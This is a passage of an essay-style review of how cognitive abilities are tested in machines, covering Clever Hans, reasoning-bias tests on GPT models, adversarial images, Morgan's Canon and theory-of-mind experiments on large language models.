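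### Clever Hans

In 1904, many Germans believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. He answered by tapping a hoof. Observers at first suspected his trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans could perform even when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of the horse Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, an essay based on her 2025 lecture. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners changed their expression slightly when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping in response. Pfungst himself gave these cues even when he tried not to.

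Sending the trainer away was a control too, but it ruled out only fraud by the trainer. Each control tests a particular explanation, so somebody has to think of the right one. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. A triangle then pushed it up, or a square pushed it down. The infants nearly always reached for the triangle afterwards, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. They had checked that the infants didn't simply prefer upward movement. But in 2012 another team noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they removed the bounce from the scene with the triangle and added one to the scene with the square, infants preferred the square. The first team's lead author disputed this with further experiments, and in 2024 a repetition of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant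 preference either way. Mitchell thinks such persistent challenges are too rare in research on AI.

### New questions for old tests

For an LLM, the most obvious equivalent of the questioner's face is its training text, which may contain the test and its answers. New questions avoid this, but Mitchell describes a subtler problem, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A model can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers, so changing the names and numbers in a famous problem may not be enough.

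Small changes to a problem can at least reveal when an answer depends on familiar wording. In one problem that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and 85% are green. When they asked how likely it was that a taxi in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In another, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball therefore costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. GPT-3 also answered 10 cents, and it gave the same answer when Binz and Schulz changed the problem to say that the bat cost $1 more "than the bat". A person might have taken that change for a misprint, but the answer about the black taxi is harder to explain that way.

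One altered problem can show that an answer is unreliable, but it is weak evidence of what a model does in general. Researchers learn more by writing many new variants, as they have done with stories about false beliefs, or by having a program generate the task. Binz and Schulz generated a gambling game in which the player sees the results of four preset choices between two options, then chooses freely either once or six times. A player with six choices left has good reason to try the less familiar option, and people tend to do so. GPT-3 did better than people at the game but showed no sign of this strategy, a difference that the winnings alone would not have revealed.

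### Reasoning errors that came and went

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, replaced the famous problems with 200 new ones. Of these, 150 were modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short sums that each have a tempting wrong answer. They came in equal numbers of three kinds:

- Price problems like the one about the bat and the ball.
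- Rate problems. If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? (7 hours, though 4 is tempting.)
- Doubling problems. If a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? (After 59 days, though 30 is tempting.)

The other 50 were trick questions with a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" Assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the doubling problems and the trick questions, and a program generated the rest. If a model fell for a trick question, the researchers checked separately that it knew the relevant fact. They also gave 500 people four questions each and excluded 45 who admitted to using outside help.

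| | Sums: correct | Sums: tempting wrong answer | Trick questions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest models seldom gave the tempting wrong answer, because most of their answers made little sense. Two of them got 15% of the problems right, but almost all of these were rate problems, which a model can solve by repeating the most common number in the question. The human-like error therefore appeared as models improved, then disappeared as they improved further.

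GPT-3's errors probably weren't due to poor arithmetic, since its wrong answers also took arithmetic, such as halving 60. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, removed the phrases that set the traps. GPT-3 then got every price problem right, and 98% of the problems that had involved doubling or tripling. It had apparently been subtracting or dividing to solve an easier problem than the one it was given. Psychologists explain people's errors in much the same way, so this is some evidence of a shared process of calculation. The reasons for choosing the easier calculation could still be quite different. People may choose it because it comes to mind easily, and GPT-3 may choose it because words like "half" usually appear with division in its training text.

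The reason the later models did so much better is also unclear. Most of their answers to the sums included written working, which can help a model. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. But when they told the later models not to explain their reasoning, GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88%, and GPT-3.5's didn't change significantly. Written working therefore can't account for most of the improvement.

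Practice on similar problems is harder to rule out. Two solved examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on rate problems from 2% to 92%, and seven raised it on doubling problems from 12% to 92%. Price problems took about 30 examples to reach 78%. A few dozen such problems in the later models' training could explain much of their success on these problems. This explanation is less plausible for the trick questions, which have little in common, although ten examples raised GPT-3's score on them from 18% to over 64%. OpenAI had also changed how it trained models on human feedback, which could also explain the improvement, but it published too little about this change for outsiders to tell the explanations apart.

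Because the questions were new, the models could not have memorised these particular answers, but they may have learned the trick behind a whole family of problems. The results are good evidence for the trait claim that one version of GPT-3 had a stable tendency to make certain mistakes. The later scores are much weaker evidence that its successors were more reflective.

Even a correct answer to a new problem can come from an unintended rule. Mitchell and others tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. When the models produced the right grid, they described the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A model's description may not match the rule it used, but counting only correct grids would miss this difference between models and people.

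### Failures that don't show inability

Early experiments seemed to show that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the reward. Later studies using several measures suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

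Voudouris and colleagues compare this with LLMs' difficulty adding large numbers. An LLM receives a common number such as 100 as a single token, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 reaches it in chunks that may not line up digit by digit. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly, so their errors were partly due to how the numbers were split into tokens.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. People and machines may perform differently because of how researchers gave them the task. A fair comparison of competence requires giving both similar help and similar obstacles.

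A dispute about grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. In the sentence "The dog that the cats that the boy owns chase is tired", "chase" has to agree with "cats" and "is" with "dog", although a clause separates each verb from its noun. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, so he added a few examples to the models' prompts to compensate. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people were tested on.

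The examples could have taught the models a shortcut, just as two examples were enough for GPT-3 to solve rate problems by repeating a number. Training and feedback could have taught people a shortcut too. The reanalysis removes the evidence that people were better at this grammar, but it doesn't show that the models process it as people do.

Millière and Rathkopf call the underlying mistake auxiliary oversight, which means blaming a failure on a lack of competence when something incidental to the competence may have caused it. They take an example from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who studied whether models distinguish "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Researchers can ask a model which sentence is better, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The models often did better on the second measure. Answering the question requires the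 extra skill of judging grammar explicitly. Young children can also speak grammatically without being able to discuss grammar.

They also argue that researchers draw conclusions from LLMs' failures but not from their successes. This is too sweeping, since researchers in machine psychology often attribute abilities to LLMs that pass tests. But they are right that failures need controls too.

The danger is that defenders can blame any failure on something incidental. This explanation is convincing when researchers remove the suspected obstacle and performance improves, as with the tokens. Buckner warns that people can understand a competence in different ways, so that a difference in what they value looks like a disagreement about facts.

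An experiment on analogies by Martha Lewis and Mitchell is harder to interpret. In their puzzles, if abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt. They rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues had earlier reported that LLMs were as good as people at analogies. They replied that the rearranged alphabets required counting, which the models did badly without help from a program. If so, a model that can use a program to count should solve the puzzles. That would support the claim that the models can find analogies, but they would still differ from people, who needed no such help.

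A researcher can also deny a competence when the model succeeds, on the grounds that a solution isn't genuine if it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this view mechanistic chauvinism. Suppose a model has learned a method of addition that people don't use, and the method works for new numbers. It would be chauvinistic to deny that the model can add, but not to deny that it adds as people do, because its method is different.

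### An inflated picture of people

Comparisons can also go wrong because researchers overestimate people. Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which means defining an ability by its human form and exaggerating how well humans perform. For example, critics underestimate how much an infant sees when they object that networks need millions of pictures to learn what an infant learns from playing with a toy once. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At ten to twelve images a second, roughly the rate below which motion stops looking continuous, that makes 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain may replay these many times during sleep.

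Buckner also discusses adversarial images, which are designed to mislead networks. Some are photographs with tiny changes, like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. Others, called fooling images, look like meaningless patterns, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. Both kinds seem to show that networks see very differently from people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) pointed out that few researchers had checked how people would label such images if they had to choose a label, as a network does.

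Researchers showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a random label from another image, and asked them to guess which label the network had chosen. People guessed correctly 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When the alternative was the network's second choice, 91% still did better than chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% did better than chance, and the result was similar when the researchers just asked them what each image was.

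Buckner took this as evidence that the networks' answers are less alien than they seem. A person can say that a picture looks a bit like a bagel but isn't one, whereas these networks had to choose a label. Perhaps the networks correctly detect what an image looks like but can't distinguish that from what it is.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the agreement was much weaker than it sounds. With 48 labels to choose from, a person guessing at random would match the network on one image on average. Anyone who matched it on two or more images counted as doing better than chance, and so did half of those who matched it on just one. By this measure, 45% of people guessing at random would have agreed with the network. On average, participants chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.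 None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half of the images or more.

Dujmović and colleagues then chose harder alternatives for ten of the images. For example, the network had labelled a bright orange curve as a volcano, so they offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as well. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. This suggests that people had been using simple features such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels. When the team used less recognisable images that the network gave the same labels, people agreed with it less often than expected by chance.

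Buckner is still right that it isn't fair to compare a person who can reject every label with a network that can't. But for most of the images, the network's label wasn't the one people chose most often, so their choices are poor evidence that the network's labels describe what the images look like to us. Correcting one bias had led to some false credit. Human and machine vision may still have something in common. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes designed to mislead networks also influence people.

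### Should denial be the default?

Many researchers would rather risk denying an ability than credit one falsely. Researchers who study animal behaviour have a traditional rule for avoiding false credit, Morgan's Canon, which is not to explain behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it adequately. Buckner explains in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that the lower processes are usually reflexes, instincts and simple learning by association. Experimenters look for a task that an animal couldn't solve by any of these.

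The rule is harder to apply to networks. Morgan ranked processes by their place in psychological evolution and development, but networks have no comparable history. Whether a network more easily memorises thousands of sums or learns to add may depend on how much memory it has, so we can't assume that memorising is the lower process. We can't use the Canon to decide in advance which explanation is simpler. Millière and Rathkopf quote Sober's view that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". The Canon is still a useful reminder to test simpler explanations.

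Some critics of AI seem to favour a stricter rule, which Rushing (2024) calls the overattribution heuristic in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Under this rule, behaviour is not evidence that an AI system has a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think it could be. One such reason would be symbol grounding, a connection between the system's words and the things they refer to. Rushing finds the rule in work by Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus, and argues that it has an absurd consequence.

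Let H mean that a system has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the theoretical feature, such as grounding. Rushing expresses the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). A pass alone leaves the probability of the ability unchanged.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the system has the feature, a pass makes the ability more likely.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If it lacks the feature, a failure makes the ability less likely.
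4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Among systems that pass, the feature makes the ability more likely.

A system that fails the test is therefore more likely to have the feature than one that passes. By conditions 2 and 3, a pass raises the probability of the ability both with and without the feature. Condition 1 requires these increases to cancel out overall, which is possible only if a pass makes the feature less likely.

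For example, suppose the ability has a probability of 0.9 in systems that pass and have the feature, 0.3 in those that pass without it, 0.5 in those that fail with it, and 0.1 in those that fail without it. If 20% of the systems that pass have the feature, the probability of the ability after a pass is 0.42. The probability after a failure is the same only if 80% of the systems that fail have the feature.

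A critic could retreat to the claim that behaviour is only very weak evidence. Rushing replies that this usually leads to the same absurdity, unless one thinks passing is very common. But passing may well be common among LLMs trained on human text, and a sceptic can also avoid the absurdity in another way. Suppose a sceptic thinks the ability is impossible without the feature, gives an LLM a 1% chance of having the feature, and thinks half of the systems with the feature have the ability. If systems with the ability pass 90% of the time and all others pass 70% of the time, a pass raises both probabilities slightly, as it should, from 1% to about 1.14% for the feature and from 0.5% to about 0.64% for the ability.

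This sceptic doesn't need a special rule against behavioural evidence. The pass counts for little because the starting probability is low and 70% of systems without the ability also pass. Better controls could lower that rate, but a rule that dismissed behaviour from the start would remove the reason to improve the test. The rule would also be risky for the people Rushing has in mind, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities such as deception, because they could miss a real one.

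### Which assumptions controls can test

Controls are most useful for testing the assumption that a model's success or failure has the same cause as a person's. Removing a trap phrase or changing the numbers can show that the causes differ. Showing that they are the same is much harder, because each control tests only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

Matching the instructions and possible answers supports the equivalence assumption by removing some, but not all, of the reasons why the same score might mean different things for people and models. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test also tend to make less biased decisions outside the test. To conclude from GPT-4's 96% that it was more reflective than people, researchers would have to show that the test also predicts GPT-4's decisions outside the test, which they can't do by improving the sums.

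Whether controls can test the existence assumption depends on the construct. If the ability to add means getting sums right by a method that works for new numbers, enough varied new sums can give strong evidence that a network has it. Such evidence is harder to get for intuition, in the sense of an answer that feels right before one has thought about it. Hagendorff and Fabi call GPT-3's errors intuition-like, but say that real intuitions "obviously never occur" in such models. They may be right, but their 200 questions could not have shown that such models lack intuitions in this sense.

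## Theory-of-mind tests given to language models

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Since 2023, researchers have published many tests of theory of mind in LLMs and have drawn opposite conclusions from them. They disagree more about what a right answer from an LLM means than about the scores.

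### The false-belief task

In the best-known test, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it. Sally didn't see the move, so she should look in the basket.

A young child who doesn't yet understand that people can be wrong will say "the box", because that is where the marble is. Psychologists designed the task to detect this mistake by making the right answer depend on what Sally believes, not on what the child knows. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that participants also have to say where the object really is. This second question identifies children who said "the basket" because they missed the move.

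*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) discusses two requirements that the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti set for a test of theory of mind. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and success must not be explainable by a simpler process. The Sally story always meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on who takes the test. Few four-year-olds know many stories in which someone leaves a room and an object is moved, but an LLM's training text contains plenty. An LLM could learn from them that the answer is the place the story mentions first, and pass without any idea of what Sally believes. To detect this strategy, researchers need matching stories in which Sally watches the object being moved.

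### Kosinski's claim and the first objections

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 LLMs two kinds of false-belief task. One was like the Sally story. In the other, a character called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. The model has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in LLMs or the classic tasks don't measure it in people.

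Comparing GPT-4 with six-year-olds relies on the equivalence assumption, and inferring a theory of mind from its score relies on the same-cause assumption. Writing new stories guards against contamination but doesn't test either assumption. Kosinski gives two options but omits a third, that the tasks measure theory of mind in children but not in LLMs. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself.

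Tomer Ullman tested the same-cause assumption in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn and the label shouldn't have mattered. GPT-3.5, which had solved the original, still answered that Sam would expect chocolate. In other versions the character couldn't read, or had already heard from a friend what was in the container. The failures suggested that GPT-3.5 was reproducing a familiar story about a misleading label rather than working out what Sam knew.

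Ullman assumed people would find the changes trivial. James Strachan and colleagues checked this in 2024 and found that people also did worse on the altered stories, though LLMs did significantly worse than people. They also compared people and LLMs on a wider set of tests, including false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, and found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better. Testing people on the same questions is a large improvement on guessing how they would score. But equal scores can indicate different abilities, so the comparison only partly tests the equivalence assumption and barely tests the same-cause assumption.

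Other researchers built ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that models get wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 9% on these stories and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Because the program selects difficult stories, these scores show that failures are easy to find but don't measure how often models fail on ordinary stories. Developers have since replaced all the models in these early studies.

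### Human-like answers or human-like computation

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, think much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. One question is whether an LLM infers the same mental states as people do from someone's actions. Another is whether it infers them by the same computation. A still stronger claim is that this computation is literally a theory, an internal model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the reasoner runs backwards to explain what someone did. Good scores on standard tests support the first of these claims, while failures on altered stories count against the two stronger ones, so both sides may be right.

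Hu and colleagues want tests to address computation, which would mean investigating the same-cause assumption instead of relying on it. One difficulty is that psychologists don't agree on what f is in people. Some have proposed that we use a theory, others that we imagine ourselves making the other person's decision, and others that we read mental states directly from visible cues. Until this is settled, researchers can show that an LLM's method differs from a particular account of the human method, but they can't show that it is the same as ours.

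Altered stories can also be flawed tests. An LLM may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. The wording can also mislead. In one published item, a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly," its label reads "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody in the story will be confused, a hint that a child watching puppets doesn't get.

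Hu and colleagues recommend benchmarks that systematically vary the parts of the human theory, such as BigToM, which varies what characters want, see and believe. But a small network can pass BigToM after training on examples from it. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, trained three language models on part of each of four benchmarks and tested them on the rest. The models had between 110 and 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On BigToM they averaged 97% when the story didn't state the character's initial belief and 93% when it did. They scored between 97% and 100% on another benchmark, SimpleToM, but only 49% to 66% on the other two, FANToM and Common-ToM.

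A survey of 16 studies led Soubki and Rambow to run this experiment. Nearly all the studies checked their questions for problems that a person would notice, but fewer than half checked for patterns that only a machine would exploit, such as an overlap in wording between the story and the right answer. Five studies, including the one by Strachan and colleagues, reported or probably implied better-than-human scores, and none of the five checked for such patterns.

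The survey questions the same-cause assumption, and the training experiment gives a rough way to test it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the experiment helps estimate how likely a system without theory of mind is to pass. If a small network can learn to pass from a few thousand examples, a pass by a large one is weak evidence of theory of mind. However, the small networks were trained on the benchmark, and most LLMs in the survey were not. The result therefore shows that BigToM contains patterns a network can learn, but it doesn't show that any particular LLM used them. The two benchmarks may also be easier than the others.

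The existence assumption gets less attention. In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone should accept that LLMs have beliefs that researchers could test. In their view, a right answer shows only that an LLM can reproduce patterns in what people write about minds. They point out that LLMs do much worse on planning problems when researchers disguise the names. That is a good reason to doubt the models' planning, but it doesn't settle whether they can track what a character knows. Many experimenters avoid the existence assumption by treating theory of mind as a skill. De Haan and colleagues say that, for their purposes, acting as if one had the skill is the same as having it. Soubki and Rambow think LLMs clearly can infer mental states and that researchers should ask how reliably they do it.

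### Reasoning models and altered stories

Since Ullman's experiment, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested four such models: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them passed the ordinary Sally story. On a harder version, about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

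Ullman's stories had been public for years and might have been in the training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They scored the models on seven stories, with two questions each, and gave half marks for answers that were nearly right or that the model later corrected. The models did well on five of the stories, where Claude got full marks with its reasoning on and 70% with it off.

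In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the experimenters asked why, Claude changed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably, rather than giving them a new ability. This is plausible, but being asked "Why?" can also be a hint that the first answer was wrong, and Claude began its reply by agreeing that the experimenters were right to question that answer.

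Nearly every model failed on the other two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes home and enters the room. The expected answer is that he will look for the flower on the suitcase, because he can see it there. Every model answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the story is easy only for someone who can picture the room. The wording may also contribute to the failure, since the story ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, as a false-belief story might. The researchers didn't give the stories to people, so we can't tell how much of the failure is specific to LLMs. The new stories test the same-cause assumption, but testing equivalence would also require human scores.

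Results that de Haan and colleagues took from an earlier study suggest that some reasoning models overcorrected. In the stories in the benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, a character either misses a change or knows about it.

| | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99.5% | 28.5% |

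GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that does not write out its reasoning in this way. A model that treated every story as one about a false belief would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Two of the reasoning models came close to this, so a perfect score on false-belief stories alone could be misleading. More reasoning did not always make this bias worse, since o1's score on true-belief stories rose from 37% with low effort to 49% with high effort.

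### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

People usually use what they can infer about others, but LLMs don't always do so. Yin and colleagues report that in the SimpleToM study, GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of the questions about characters' mental states, but only about 50% of those about what the characters would do next and 15% of those that required it to judge the characters' behaviour.

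Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for LLMs are broken because they measure only the ability to predict others, which the paper calls literal theory of mind. They want tests of functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others. Tests for people can leave out adaptation because experimenters take for granted that people act on their predictions. Assuming the same of LLMs is a case of the equivalence assumption, and experimenters can test it by measuring both abilities in one game.

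Riemer and colleagues had LLMs play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. They recorded how often the model predicted the opponent's move, and calculated its regret, which is how many fewer points it scored than the best possible play would have. If the opponent always plays rock, the best play is always paper. Choosing at random gives an average regret of 1 point a round.

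| | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent's moves well but barely used those predictions when choosing its own. Playing all three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it misses the chance to beat a predictable one. Even when the experimenters told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, it fell 0.24 points a round short of perfect play. The fourth model, a smaller network that learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model, played far better than its predictions would have allowed. But against an opponent that reacted to its moves, its prediction accuracy fell to 39% and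 its regret rose to 0.91.

In these models, skill at predicting did not indicate skill at adapting, or the reverse, so the equivalence assumption fails. This doesn't tell us whether the models had a theory of mind in any richer sense, because noticing that someone has played rock thirty times in a row requires no thought about their mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and use "theory of mind" only to describe behaviour. The first two models in the table date from 2023, and newer models may not have the same weakness, since the reasoning model showed the reverse pattern.

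Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used opponents that can't be beaten by spotting a simple habit. Between August and October 2025, they compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and models always played the employee, against a program that tracked their choices and allowed for how its own choices would affect their expectations. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people, and the other three models earned much less. Those three improved when the experimenters asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 caught up with people.

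For two of the models, Sohail and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their explanation that the improvement came from better reasoning about the employer. With the extra instruction, DeepSeek's average winnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1 a round, although its predictions were no better than guesses. Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than guesses. The instruction may have helped simply by making the models less rigid. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1% of rounds without it and in 40% with it, and groups that switched more often generally earned more.

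Sohail and colleagues also compared mathematical models of a player to try to identify the strategy behind the choices. In the simplest learning model, the player repeats choices that have paid well. In another, the player estimates how often the employer inspects and acts on that estimate. In the most sophisticated, the player also considers how the employer will react to the player's choices. This last model fitted both people and GPT-5 best. It also reproduced how much people worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. It reproduced GPT-5's work and earnings too, but predicted switching in 43% of rounds, when GPT-5 had switched in 53%.

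The second game was rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. The experimenters renamed the moves J, Q and Z for the LLMs, because LLMs are known to favour certain moves under their usual names. GPT-5 earned more than people. Its results improved as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. In this game, different mathematical models best fitted the choices of people and GPT-5. People seemed to keep revising their estimate of how many steps ahead the opponent was reasoning, whereas a simpler model of reasoning several steps ahead was enough for GPT-5. This difference is uncertain, because the human model fitted GPT-5's choices equally well before it was penalised for being more complex.

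This design tests the same-cause assumption better than a story can, because each strategy predicts a different sequence of choices. But identifying a strategy doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it, and Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't look inside these closed models. The comparison still relies on the equivalence assumption. The LLMs saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5 may have scored better partly because it had a better record of the game.

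### One theory or many habits

If theory of mind is a theory, the same principles should apply whatever the story is about. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for such principles, whether or not they matched the ones humans use. They tested one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024.

In the first setting, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each may hold apples, oranges or both. The experimenters told GPT-4o what each held, what Jason believed each held and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. They tested all 243 combinations. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes, so "the box" is the right answer 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a program that took account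 of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the distance, and less well with one that always answered "the box".

The second setting had the same logical structure, but two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, replaced the containers, and two genres, action and romance, replaced the fruit. A model with one general theory of mind should make matching predictions in both settings, but GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When it had to infer a mental state from an action, its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly matched (0.18).

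Finally, Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o gave consistent answers within one setting. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should predict that a Jason who likes oranges will walk to the basket, even if both answers are wrong. GPT-4o often failed this test too. The researchers conclude that it had no single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.

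This study tests the existence assumption most directly. Muchovej and colleagues define theory of mind as a causal model with certain properties, state what would count as evidence against GPT-4o having it, and find such evidence. The study doesn't need the equivalence assumption, because it compares GPT-4o with itself. Its weakest point is the claim that the two settings are equivalent. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a different sort of burden from walking fifty steps, and a sensible person might make different predictions. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rule-based programs rather than people, so we don't know how closely a person's answers in the two settings would have matched. However, the difference between the settings is a poor explanation for contradictions within a single setting, which are the stronger evidence. They expected other LLMs to do no better,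 but the experiment didn't test this, and GPT-4o was not a reasoning model.

Behaviour can show that a model's answers don't come from one theory, but it is less useful for finding out where they do come from. Sahin and colleagues studied the internal workings of two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, as the models solved simple false-belief stories. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They gave a model two stories that differed in one respect, copied the output of a single head from one run into the other, and measured how far this shifted the model towards a different answer.

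The important heads were a group in the middle layers, which detected whether the character's belief still matched the world, and a later group, which retrieved the answer. Sahin and colleagues then replaced the belief with an old photograph of something that had since moved, a control that Deborah Zaitchik had used with preschool children in 1990. They also tried short Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Neither task involves anybody's mind, but in Qwen much the same heads were important. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code. Adding the signal from the photograph stories to Qwen's heads changed its answers about beliefs as strongly as adding the signal from the belief stories did, and the signal from code had about 75% as much effect. Transfer in other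 directions was weaker, and the code signal had only 23% of the photograph signal's effect on answers about photographs.

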